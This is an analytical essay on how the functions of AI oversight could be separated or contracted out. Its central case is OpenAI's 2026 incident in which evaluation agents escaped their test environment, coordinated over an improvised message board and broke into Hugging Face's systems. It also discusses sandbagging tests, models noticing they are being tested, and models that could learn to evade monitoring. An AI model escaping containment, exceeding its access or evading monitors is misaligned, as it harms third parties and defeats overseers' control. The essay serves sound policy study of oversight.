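# Separating and contracting out the functions of AI oversight

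## The functions of AI oversight and who performs them now

AI oversight is the work of checking the companies that build advanced AI systems and, when necessary, stopping them. It consists of several jobs, called oversight functions. Standard-setting defines what counts as safe enough. Evaluation tests a model or its safeguards to learn what the model can do and how it behaves. Audit checks whether the company followed its rules and described its conduct truthfully. Someone then makes the release decision. Once a model is running, monitoring looks for signs of trouble, incident reporting informs those who need to know, containment stops the damage, investigation establishes the cause, and enforcement penalises the company or forces it to change.

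In 2026, AI companies still perform most oversight functions themselves. Proposals to change this differ mainly in which functions would move and who would take them over.

### GPT-5.6, from testing to lawsuit

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, with Sol as the flagship. OpenAI judged the models by its own Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a launch, OpenAI treated all three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and found that none reached that level in AI self-improvement.

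Other developers write their own standards too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores measure what the documents promise, which may be more or less than what the companies do. Many of the policies use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final say. Legislators have nonetheless built on these documents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law summarised in Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, covers every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, including the duty to write, publish and comply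 with a framework. In the EU, companies that sign the AI Act's Code of Practice give their frameworks to the EU AI Office, and the frameworks must meet criteria listed in the code.

More organisations took part in evaluating GPT-5.6. Besides OpenAI's own tests, the system card lists work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on whether the model would undermine safeguards, and by Apollo Research, an AI safety group, on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. SecureBio, which works on biological risk, also ran its own tests. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the launch candidate beat every earlier model on three of four benchmarks of biological knowledge. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) also examined Sol, and noted that tests of this kind cannot establish whether a later model that misbehaves less has improved or has learned to evade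 the monitoring. Telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not include.

The release decision was OpenAI's. The company concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risks, and launched.

The serious incident happened in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Sol agents played a smaller part, reproducing one exploit and copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset. A check that applies only before public release would not have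 covered the model responsible for most of the intrusion.

OpenAI was also responsible for monitoring, but it detected the problem late. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know what this finding meant. They had the affected software rebuilt, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19.

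Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the break-in publicly, on July 16, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. OpenAI discovered its role on July 20, notified Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly on July 21. SB 53 provides a formal channel for reporting such incidents by requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services.

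OpenAI handled containment on its own side, stopping the evaluation runs and quarantining the research model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model. For the investigation, it brought in CrowdStrike, a commercial security firm, as an adviser, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to assess the agents' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13. That period excludes the agents' first message to one another, on May 12, and the missed warning in late May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*,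 METR has since urged independent root-cause investigations of such incidents, which could take weeks or months.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took enforcement action against OpenAI under laws that are not specific to AI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he sued the company for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He is seeking monitoring systems, secure testing environments, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

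Audit hardly figures in this history. Seven of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues scored earned nothing at all for internal audit.

### The bodies that share the work

The US federal government tests AI models through a small centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then and had no permanent legal standing. Its position has since weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),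 an Associated Press story of November 8, reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

A separate federal scheme operates through the National Security Agency (NSA). Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, creates a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of new models. The government asks developers whose models cross the threshold to voluntarily give it access for up to 30 days before they first release the models to selected partners. The White House said on August 3 that its voluntary testing framework was final, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details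 under wraps*, found no public framework document, metrics, or start date.

| Who | Functions now | On what footing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Standard-setting, evaluation, release decision, monitoring, containment, first investigation | Own policies, with publication and reporting duties in some places |
| METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio | Evaluation; in METR's case also investigation | Agreement with the developer |
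| Commercial security firms such as CrowdStrike | Support for investigation | Engagement by the developer |
| CAISSI | Evaluation before release | Voluntary agreements |
| NSA | Standard-setting and classification of models by cyber capability | Executive order; developers take part voluntarily |
| UK AI Security Institute | Evaluation | Government research body, not a regulator |
| EU AI Office | Review of frameworks, enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose models | Binding law |
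| California | Receipt of incident reports, enforcement | Binding law |

More change is likely in Washington. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI safety bill, to expand incident reporting and to require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. The companies have had a voluntary pact with the White House since September. It covers internal evaluation, external audit and board oversight, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, but as of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

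### Separation, contracting out, delegation and duplication

People who propose to "outsource" AI oversight may mean any of four arrangements, and these carry different risks.

Separation means giving two functions to different bodies, public or private. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the attorney general handles enforcement in court. The state contracts neither function out to a private firm. Under the NSA scheme, by contrast, the agency's director both sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside party with the necessary expertise is there to catch errors.

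Contracting out means paying an outside body to perform a function under agreed terms. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department do this by having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out independent assessments. The department already has contracts with these centres that restrict their outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. A developer also contracts out when it pays an outside firm to test its model.

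Delegation goes further, because it gives another body the power to make a binding decision. If the agencies had to accept the research centre's verdict on whether a model crossed the threshold, the centre would be making the decision and the agencies would only be carrying it out, even if the staff, the tests and the contract stayed the same. Much of the argument over private oversight is about this step. It is easy to miss because an agency that lacks the expertise to question its contractor has delegated the decision in practice, whatever the contract says.

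Duplication means having two or more bodies perform the same function on the same system. METR and Apollo Research both looked at whether Sol could tell a test from real use. METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment. Apollo, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, found that Sol stated such awareness far less often than the previous model had. The two findings are compatible, since a model may notice a test without saying so, but a reader with only Apollo's result might have concluded that Sol noticed tests less often than the previous model. The duplication was only partial. SecureBio's biology tests could not have caught a mistake in Apollo's work on sandbagging, so a long list of testers does not necessarily mean that anything was checked twice.

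### Evaluation, audit, certification and licences

Evaluation and auditing are different jobs, though journalists and legislators often use "evaluator" and "auditor" for the same people. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes evaluators as a profession that audits systems. SecureBio's work on Sol was evaluation, because it measured what the model could do. An auditor of OpenAI would check the company's conduct, records and claims against a stated standard, such as whether it ran the tests its framework calls for, or whether the warning in late May went where the company's procedures said it should. An audit therefore requires a standard precise enough that a company can fail to meet it. Stelling and colleagues doubt that most current frameworks qualify, because their commitments are too vague for an outsider to determine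 whether a company has kept them. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Certification is a formal statement by a verifier that a system or company meets a standard. Benchmark scores and critical reports are not certificates. A certificate is useful because customers, insurers or regulators can rely on it without repeating the work. For the same reason, a careless certificate does more harm than a careless test that nobody relies on.

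"Licence" has two meanings in this debate. A developer's licence is official permission to build or release advanced AI, and it may cover the whole company or one model at a time. A verifier's licence is permission to assess other people's systems. A government can require either without the other. The two laws on the subject that California's governor signed in 2026 concern verifiers rather than developers. One sets standards for independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators.

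### Why divide the functions at all

The question is which of these functions a government can give to separate bodies, or buy from private ones, without losing the protection the functions are meant to provide together.

People who want to divide these functions start with governments' lack of expertise and speed. According to guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, a proper evaluation takes experts in fields from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health and physical safety. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent head will struggle to employ them all. A public agency that must first recruit and train its staff is also poorly placed to keep up with AI systems that act quickly. In July, the agents went from finding exposed Hugging Face credentials to administrator-level access across several of the company's clusters in about two days.

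A developer that oversees its own model also has a conflict of interest. OpenAI wrote the standard for GPT-5.6, ran most of the tests, made the decision, did the monitoring and chose which dates outside investigators could examine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends "trust but verify" as the alternative, with third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harms after release. Moving every function to one government office would not remove the problem. Critics of CAISSI's new reporting line fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes.

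One argument against dividing oversight among several bodies is that information can get lost between them. The warning in late May failed to get from one team to another inside a single company. It would probably have been even less likely to get through between organisations with separate contracts, confidentiality terms and lawyers. Division can also make responsibility less clear, because the evaluator can say that it only ran tests, the developer that it relied on the evaluator, and the agency that it relied on both.

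Private checkers may also be weak. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators talk about being careful so that companies will let them back in. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Requiring companies by law to hire a checker does not necessarily help, because those that only want to comply tend to do the minimum.

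Public bodies can also leave gaps. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Only the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the evaluation bodies they found have the power to act on their results, so if one discovers a dangerous model, someone else has to stop it.

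## Two tests for splitting off a function

An evaluation body that discovers a dangerous model but cannot stop it may have done its own job perfectly and still left the public no safer. Besides asking how well an outside body would perform a function, one therefore has to apply the interdependence test, which is whether the function still works when the information, authority or action it depends on sits in a different organisation. If the outside body works for payment, there is also the contractibility test, which is whether the buyer can write down what it wants, check that it got it, and enforce the agreement before the damage is done. A government mainly has to worry about interdependence when it divides work among its own agencies, but it has to worry about both when it buys the work from a private firm.

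### What the whole arrangement has to guarantee

Oversight as a whole should have five safety properties, and a division of functions is acceptable only if they survive it:

- Coverage: every serious risk, in every system that could cause it, falls to some body that can examine it and do something about it.
- Independence: the people who judge a system do not gain from a favourable verdict, and nobody who does gain controls what they may see or publish.
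- Timeliness: findings and decisions arrive while there is still time to prevent or limit the harm.
- Clear responsibility: for each decision there is one body that has to make it, and everyone involved knows which body that is.
- Action on findings: a serious finding leads a body with the necessary power to fix, restrict or stop the system, or to give its reasons for leaving it alone.

Nobody can check these properties by inspecting one organisation at a time. SecureBio may test biological risk very well, but coverage depends on whether another organisation tests for cyberattacks. METR and Redwood Research had no part in building the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI chose which week of events they would examine, so the investigation was less independent than the investigators were. Oversight can also come too late even if every organisation meets its deadline. If an evaluator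 has 20 days, then a reviewing panel has 10 and an agency has 15, the process can take 45 days, while the developer releases the model on day 30.

The properties also conflict. A developer's own staff can read an alert within minutes, but they have a stake in how it is interpreted. An outsider has less of a stake but usually gets the information later. Moving a function out of the company therefore tends to make it more independent but slower, so it matters how long the delay is.

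The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety has to be assessed by looking at the whole system because it is an emergent property, one that exists only at that level. An engineer can work out a valve's reliability, the probability that it behaves as specified, by studying the valve, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Pilots can likewise carry out a landing procedure flawlessly at an airport where that procedure is dangerous. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that always runs the agreed tests correctly is reliable, but the arrangement around it can still be unsafe.

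Leveson treats safety as a problem of control and lists four conditions for controlling anything. The controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of how the system behaves, and a way to observe its present state. In AI oversight, standard-setting supplies the goal, evaluation informs the model of the system's behavior, monitoring and incident reports provide the observations, and containment and enforcement are the means of acting. A government that gives these functions to five bodies splits one control loop among them. Every link between the bodies adds delay, which limits how much of a disturbance the controller can correct.

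Her longest example is a military accident. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, the pilots were experienced, and a surveillance aircraft was controlling the area. But one officer thought she had to identify and track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area north of it thought she was tracking aircraft there too. After an earlier change in the mission, a man essential to communication between the Air Force and the Army had left, and nobody had taken over his duties. Investigators found no sign that anyone had updated the operations plan to match the new command structure. A division of work that made sense in 1991 had stopped making sense by 1994, without anyone deciding to change it.

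*Engineering a Safer World* also describes a collision between two aircraft over southern Germany in 2002. The onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions, and one crew followed the system while the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed the system, or both had followed the controller, the aircraft would have missed each other. Two competent sources of advice were more dangerous than one because nobody had made clear which took precedence.

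In *Safety-III* (2026), Leveson applies the argument to American healthcare. Many organisations have worked on patient safety since a well-known report of 1999, and accidents have fallen in some areas, such as anaesthesia. Overall progress has been limited, which she attributes to uncoordinated, piecemeal efforts. Aviation did far better by changing the system as a whole. Leveson asks that somebody design the connections between the separate organisations. The comparison with aviation is only suggestive, since hospitals and airlines differ in many other ways. It also doesn't support creating a single safety authority, because aviation has many separate organisations too.

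### Where a boundary does least harm

Even if safety belongs to the whole, it may still make sense to move some functions. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, explained why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He defined a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a non-simple way, and observed that most such systems consist of clusters, with strong interactions within each cluster and weak ones between clusters. He called these systems nearly decomposable.

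Simon's illustration is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the temperature has evened out within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days the whole building has nearly the same temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen. Simon thought the boundaries between an organisation's departments play much the same role as the walls.

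He also told a parable about the advantage of building things this way. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces whenever he puts them down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only a little work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. Dividing oversight has a similar benefit. When an evaluation firm goes bankrupt or loses its contract, the standard, the incident records and the power to enforce can survive, and another firm can take its place. That works only if each unit is stable by itself, and an evaluator with no access rights of its own isn't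 stable.

Oversight functions should be separated where little information has to pass between them, and where that information can be sent slowly or in summary. A legislature may not find such places, and could separate two functions whose staff need to talk every hour. Simon noted that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature but extremely rare among all the systems one could imagine.

The interdependence test is therefore based on what a function needs from the others and how soon it needs it. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

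| Function | What it needs from the others | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | Test methods that can measure compliance; the causes of past incidents; experience of which breaches enforcers could prove | Months |
| Evaluation | A standard to test against; access to the model and its safeguards; news of incidents that point to untested dangers | Days or weeks, before release |
| Audit | A precise standard; complete records of tests, warnings and decisions | Weeks or months |
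| Release decision | Evaluation results together with their limits; audit findings on the safeguards; power to refuse or attach conditions | Before release |
| Monitoring | Known dangers from the evaluators; access to logs; someone on duty to receive an alert | Minutes or hours |
| Incident reporting | Alerts from monitoring; a definition of what to report; a recipient who can act | Hours or days |
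| Containment | Alerts; technical control of the running system; authority to interrupt it | Minutes or hours |
| Investigation | Evidence that the containment team has preserved; access to staff and logs; freedom to choose its own scope | Evidence at once, findings in weeks or months |
| Enforcement | Facts from audits and investigations; a standard that a court can apply | Months, or days if the danger continues |

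Standard-setting looks like one of Simon's rooms, because the people who write the rules can work from periodic summaries of incidents and rarely need to hear about a particular alert the same day. Monitoring and containment are more like two cubicles in one room. Even a well-staffed monitoring contractor would have been useless if it reported weekly on the agents that broke into Hugging Face within about two days.

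A function that is loosely connected to others in ordinary times can also become tightly connected in an emergency. An investigator normally has months to establish a cause. But in the first hours after an incident, the investigator depends completely on the people containing it, who may have good reasons to wipe or rebuild the affected machines and may destroy evidence by doing so. Separate bodies can handle this if they agree beforehand on what to preserve, since they are unlikely to negotiate it well during the incident.

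### An invented example of a weak link

The drawback of a handover is easiest to see in an example with invented numbers. A specialist evaluator detects a certain kind of danger with probability 0.80. The decision-maker receives and understands its finding with probability 0.90, and then acts on it with probability 0.90. The alternative is a single organisation that includes both the decision-maker and the testers, who are less skilled than the specialist.

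| Arrangement | Danger detected | Finding gets through | Decision-maker acts | Danger leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluator and separate decision-maker | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.648 |
| One integrated body | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.662 |

Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding, so they can be multiplied. The integrated body comes out slightly ahead, although its testers are worse, because its advantage in communication (0.98/0.90, or about 1.09) is larger than the specialist's advantage in detection (0.80/0.75, or about 1.07).

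The margin is about 14 dangers in 1,000, so it would not take much to reverse the result:

- If the specialist's findings got through with a probability above about 0.919 instead of 0.90, separation would win. A duty on the decision-maker to reply to every serious finding might be enough.
- If the specialist detected more than about 81.7% of dangers, separation would win even with the poor handover.
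- If a conflict of interest made the integrated body act on fewer than about 88.2% of the findings that reached its decision-maker, separation would win. People who also want the product released might well hesitate that often.

An extra layer has the opposite effect. If the specialist had to report through a general contractor, and that step also succeeded nine times in ten, the specialist's total would fall from 0.648 to about 0.583.

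So the case for a specialist depends as much on the channel as on the specialist's skill, and a comparison of test results alone does not account for the channel. The arithmetic also leaves out false alarms, differences in how serious the dangers are, and timing, though a finding that gets through after release may be worth very little. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI oversight, so the example shows which quantities matter but not which arrangement is better.

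### What a buyer cannot put in the contract

A specialist working under contract might be capable of 0.80 but deliver less, because delivering less is cheaper and the buyer cannot tell.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, analyse when a government should provide a service itself and when it should contract the service out. They start by observing that the choice would not matter if contracts were complete, because officials could specify what they wanted in every possible situation and get the same result from a company or an employee. The choice matters when a contract leaves decisions open, because whoever owns the facility, or has the right to run it, then makes those decisions. Economists call the right to make them residual control.

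The model has a government, a manager and a facility such as a prison. Its main assumptions are as follows:

- The manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality.
- Cost-cutting saves c(e), but it also lowers the quality of the service by an amount worth b(e) to the public. Quality improvements are worth β(i) after their own costs.
- Both sides can see what the manager does, but neither could prove it to a court, so they cannot write it into the contract. Neither kind of change breaches the contract.
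- The two sides depend on each other once the work has begun. When they renegotiate, they split the gains equally.
- The government acts in the public interest. The authors later drop this assumption.

From society's point of view, the manager should choose the efforts that make c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i as large as possible. A private contractor maximises something else:

c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

The harm b(e) no longer appears in the contractor's payoff. The contractor can cut costs without permission, so it keeps the whole saving while the public bears the loss of quality. But to be paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and it gets only half the benefit. It therefore puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality.

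A public employee maximises this:

(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

The employee needs the government's approval for either kind of change, so the harm again counts in the decision. But the employee receives only a fraction of any gain. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gains that the government could not obtain without this particular employee. An employee who is easy to replace has a low λ and little reason to try anything new.

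An invented case from AI evaluation shows both effects. An evaluation contractor could replace its human experts with automated scripts. Working out how would cost $150,000 and the switch would save $1 million, but the poorer tests would cost the public $900,000, so society would lose $50,000. The contractor would still go ahead, because it would gain $850,000. A public manager would have to share with the government the $100,000 left after subtracting the public's loss from the savings. The manager would receive at most $50,000, which is less than the $150,000 cost, and so would not go ahead.

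Now suppose that someone could develop a better test for $200,000 and that it would be worth $500,000 to the public. The contractor would get half of that, $250,000, so would develop it. A public employee with a λ of 0.5 would get only $125,000, so would not. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision always costs less, while its quality may be higher or lower. Public provision is better when cost-cutting does great damage and either improvements matter little or public employees have nearly as much reason as contractors to make them. Private provision is better when cost-cutting does little damage, or when there are few costs to cut and public employees have weak incentives.

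The paper assumes that the harm from cutting costs never exceeds the saving, which may not hold for AI. It acknowledges that this rules out cases such as a prison company that saves on training its guards and causes more damage than it saves. Skipping a test of a dangerous model could be an extreme case of the same kind, saving thousands of dollars and causing a loss many times larger. Without the assumption, the contractor would have the same reason to skip the test but the harm could be greater, so the argument for public control is stronger.

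### How far a detailed contract helps

Prisons are the paper's main application, and the details resemble current arguments about AI frameworks. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, 38 of them mandatory. Many required a written policy on some subject without prescribing the policy's contents. The standards for food were specific, down to calories and the time between meals, but those on the use of force, which matters more, were vague. The contract for a private prison in Tennessee followed the association's standards closely and put three government employees permanently on site, but still left the company wide discretion over staffing.

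In 1995 the state of Tennessee compared a private prison run by the same company with two public ones, and judged all three to be of very high quality overall. But over fifteen months the private prison reported 214 injuries to staff and prisoners, against 21 and 51 at the public prisons. The state's evaluators thought different reporting practices might explain the gap. A further difficulty, then, is that if the contractor also keeps the incident records, the buyer may be unable to tell worse performance from more honest reporting.

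A detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, was a plainer failure. ESMOR won the contract from the Immigration and Naturalization Service with a low bid based partly on low wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but ESMOR was able to hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It also broke the training requirements and told its guards not to share information with the agency's officials on site. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The agency could have enforced the contract but largely did not. Hart and colleagues admit that such cases are not systematic evidence, and a few prisons cannot establish how contractors behave in general. But ESMOR does show that contractibility includes enforcement, because even a precise clause does little if the buyer has no one willing and able to act on a breach.

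Other services suggest where AI functions might fall. "The Proper Scope of Government" favours private companies for weapons production, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is valuable. Running a defined set of tests on a model is somewhat similar. The paper favours public employees for foreign policy, because nobody can say in advance what the work will require and a contractor could demand more money whenever the policy changed. Deciding what to do about a model with an unfamiliar capability is closer to this case. The paper also favours public armed forces, because a government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once, but it might have to wait for a private army to breach its contract, by which time it could be too late. Stopping a dangerous AI system raises the same concern about delay, and there are also legal limits on delegating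 such a power.

### When competition or reputation helps

Competition can make a contractor take into account the harm it would otherwise ignore. If customers buy the service themselves, can judge its quality and can choose among many suppliers, a company that cuts quality has to accept a lower price. Hart and colleagues show that under perfect competition, private suppliers make exactly the right choices. They think competition could work well for schools, where families can judge quality reasonably well, and much less well for hospitals, where patients often cannot tell whether the hospital has left out necessary care.

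AI evaluation looks more like the hospital. If a model happens never to cause an accident, buyers can't tell an evaluator that missed a rare danger from one that searched thoroughly and found nothing. They could learn more if a public body occasionally repeated an evaluation, or planted a known fault to see whether the evaluator noticed. Without some check like this, evaluators are likely to compete on what buyers can observe, which is mostly price and speed.

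It also matters who chooses. The paper considers letting judges decide which private prison a convict goes to, so that better prisons get more business. But it notes that some judges might prefer harsh prisons and others lenient ones, and that the companies would cater to these preferences. Similarly, a developer that selects and pays its own evaluator may prefer one that does not delay the launch. Competition then makes evaluators more responsive to the developer without benefiting the public.

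Reputation works under much the same conditions. A firm that hopes for future contracts has a reason to do careful work, provided that poor work is discovered and can be traced to the firm, and that future customers care. These conditions are easier to meet for an incident investigator, whose report other experts can compare with the logs, than for an evaluator whose mistakes may stay hidden for years. Reputation is weakest where failures are rare and catastrophic, because a catastrophe may be the first clear evidence of poor work.

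The government may not be a good buyer either. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician would privatise too much, because a company with a secure contract can afford a larger bribe than a manager the government can replace. Politicians who want to hand out jobs or please public-sector unions would privatise too little.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why rewarding the part of the work that the buyer can measure well can make the whole service worse.

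Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. Both sides could be right, because a reward affects how hard people work and how they divide their effort among tasks.

In the model an agent divides effort t among several tasks. The buyer does not see the effort, only signals of it that contain random error, and pays a fixed sum β plus a reward α for each signal. The best contract makes the following as large as possible, given that the agent will respond to the rewards in whatever way suits the agent:

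B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

B is the benefit to the buyer and C is the cost of the effort to the agent. The last term is the cost of making a cautious agent's income depend on luck. It grows with the agent's aversion to risk (r), the error in the signals (Σ) and the strength of the rewards. In the paper's main case, C depends only on the agent's total effort, so a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the others.

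So a buyer should reward an activity less when the activities that compete with it for attention are hard to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the buyer can measure part of the work well. A government that paid an evaluator for each completed test, or gave a bonus for speed, would get many quick tests but probably less of the slow search for dangers that nobody has yet described, which is much of the reason for hiring an expert.

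A fixed fee does not make anybody work hard. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest also restricting the agent's other activities, and find that such restrictions are most useful when the main job is hard to measure. This supports the Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centres in one respect, because the centres' contracts already limit what they may do for others. A commercial firm that tests models and also sells consulting to developers has a more attractive use for its time than patient testing.

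According to the paper, an employer who can divide many small tasks between two agents should make only one agent responsible for each task. One agent should get the tasks that are easier to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the rest, with weak rewards. Applied to evaluation, this would mean that one contractor runs standard benchmarks at a price per test, while a separate team with a fixed budget looks for the unexpected.

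There are two reasons for caution. First, this part of the model needs extra assumptions to be tractable, and it does not count the value of having a second body check the first. Second, a division that suits the contracts may fail the interdependence test. For example, an odd benchmark result is often the best clue to an unexpected danger, but the benchmark contractor has little reason to pass it on unless somebody also pays for that.

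### The US Atomic Energy Commission

Governments have split up regulators before, and official inquiries have recorded some of the results. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, partly to end the conflict between these two roles. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

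Promotion and regulation pass the interdependence test fairly well. The regulator needs research from the people developing reactors but can usually wait for it, and the Act required the research agency to provide the research services the NRC needed. Contractibility was hardly an issue, since both bodies were public.

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. It reported that October that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's regulatory practice. The split had left these habits in place because the NRC took over its predecessor's regulatory staff and rules.

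Kemeny's commission also described two warnings that did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island before the accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly interrupted the emergency cooling, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. After Davis-Besse, an engineer at the company that had designed both reactors asked it to send plants clearer instructions, and an NRC official separately pointed out the likelihood of such an error. The 1974 reform had been about independence, but carrying lessons from one plant to another was a matter of timeliness and action on findings, and needed its own channel.

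### The US Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, a bureau of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them, and enforced safety offshore. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill. A month later, the Interior Secretary ordered that the bureau be split up. By October 2011 one new bureau handled leasing, a second handled safety and environmental enforcement, and a separate office collected the revenue.

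*Deep Water*, the January 2011 report of the presidential commission on the spill, concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the old bureau at the expense of safety. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument. An organisation responsible for both revenue and safety will drift towards revenue, because it can count dollars but not the blowouts it prevented. That made it sensible to separate the two functions.

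The split could not fix the other weaknesses the presidential commission found. The bureau's inspectors had lacked training and expertise, and the government had relied heavily on technical standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which is also the industry's lobbying organisation. This was a contractibility problem even without a contract, because the government was using a private body's work and lacked the expertise to notice where it was too weak. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau still had long-standing deficiencies in investigation and enforcement.

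The division also created a new dependency. The leasing bureau reviewed a company's exploration plan, and the safety bureau reviewed its application to drill the well. The bureaus now had to share knowledge that a single office had once held.

### UK bank supervision and Northern Rock

British financial regulation is the clearest case of a boundary in the wrong place. From 1997, three authorities shared responsibility for financial stability. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England looked after the financial system as a whole and could lend to a bank in an emergency, and the Treasury handled legislation and authorised public support. A memorandum of understanding set out their roles.

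In ordinary times this arrangement was nearly decomposable. The Bank of England could manage with general information about the banks, and the FSA did not need daily contact with the Treasury. In a crisis, each needed the others within days or hours. Only the FSA knew a failing bank in detail, only the Bank of England could lend to it on the necessary scale, and only the Treasury could put public money behind it.

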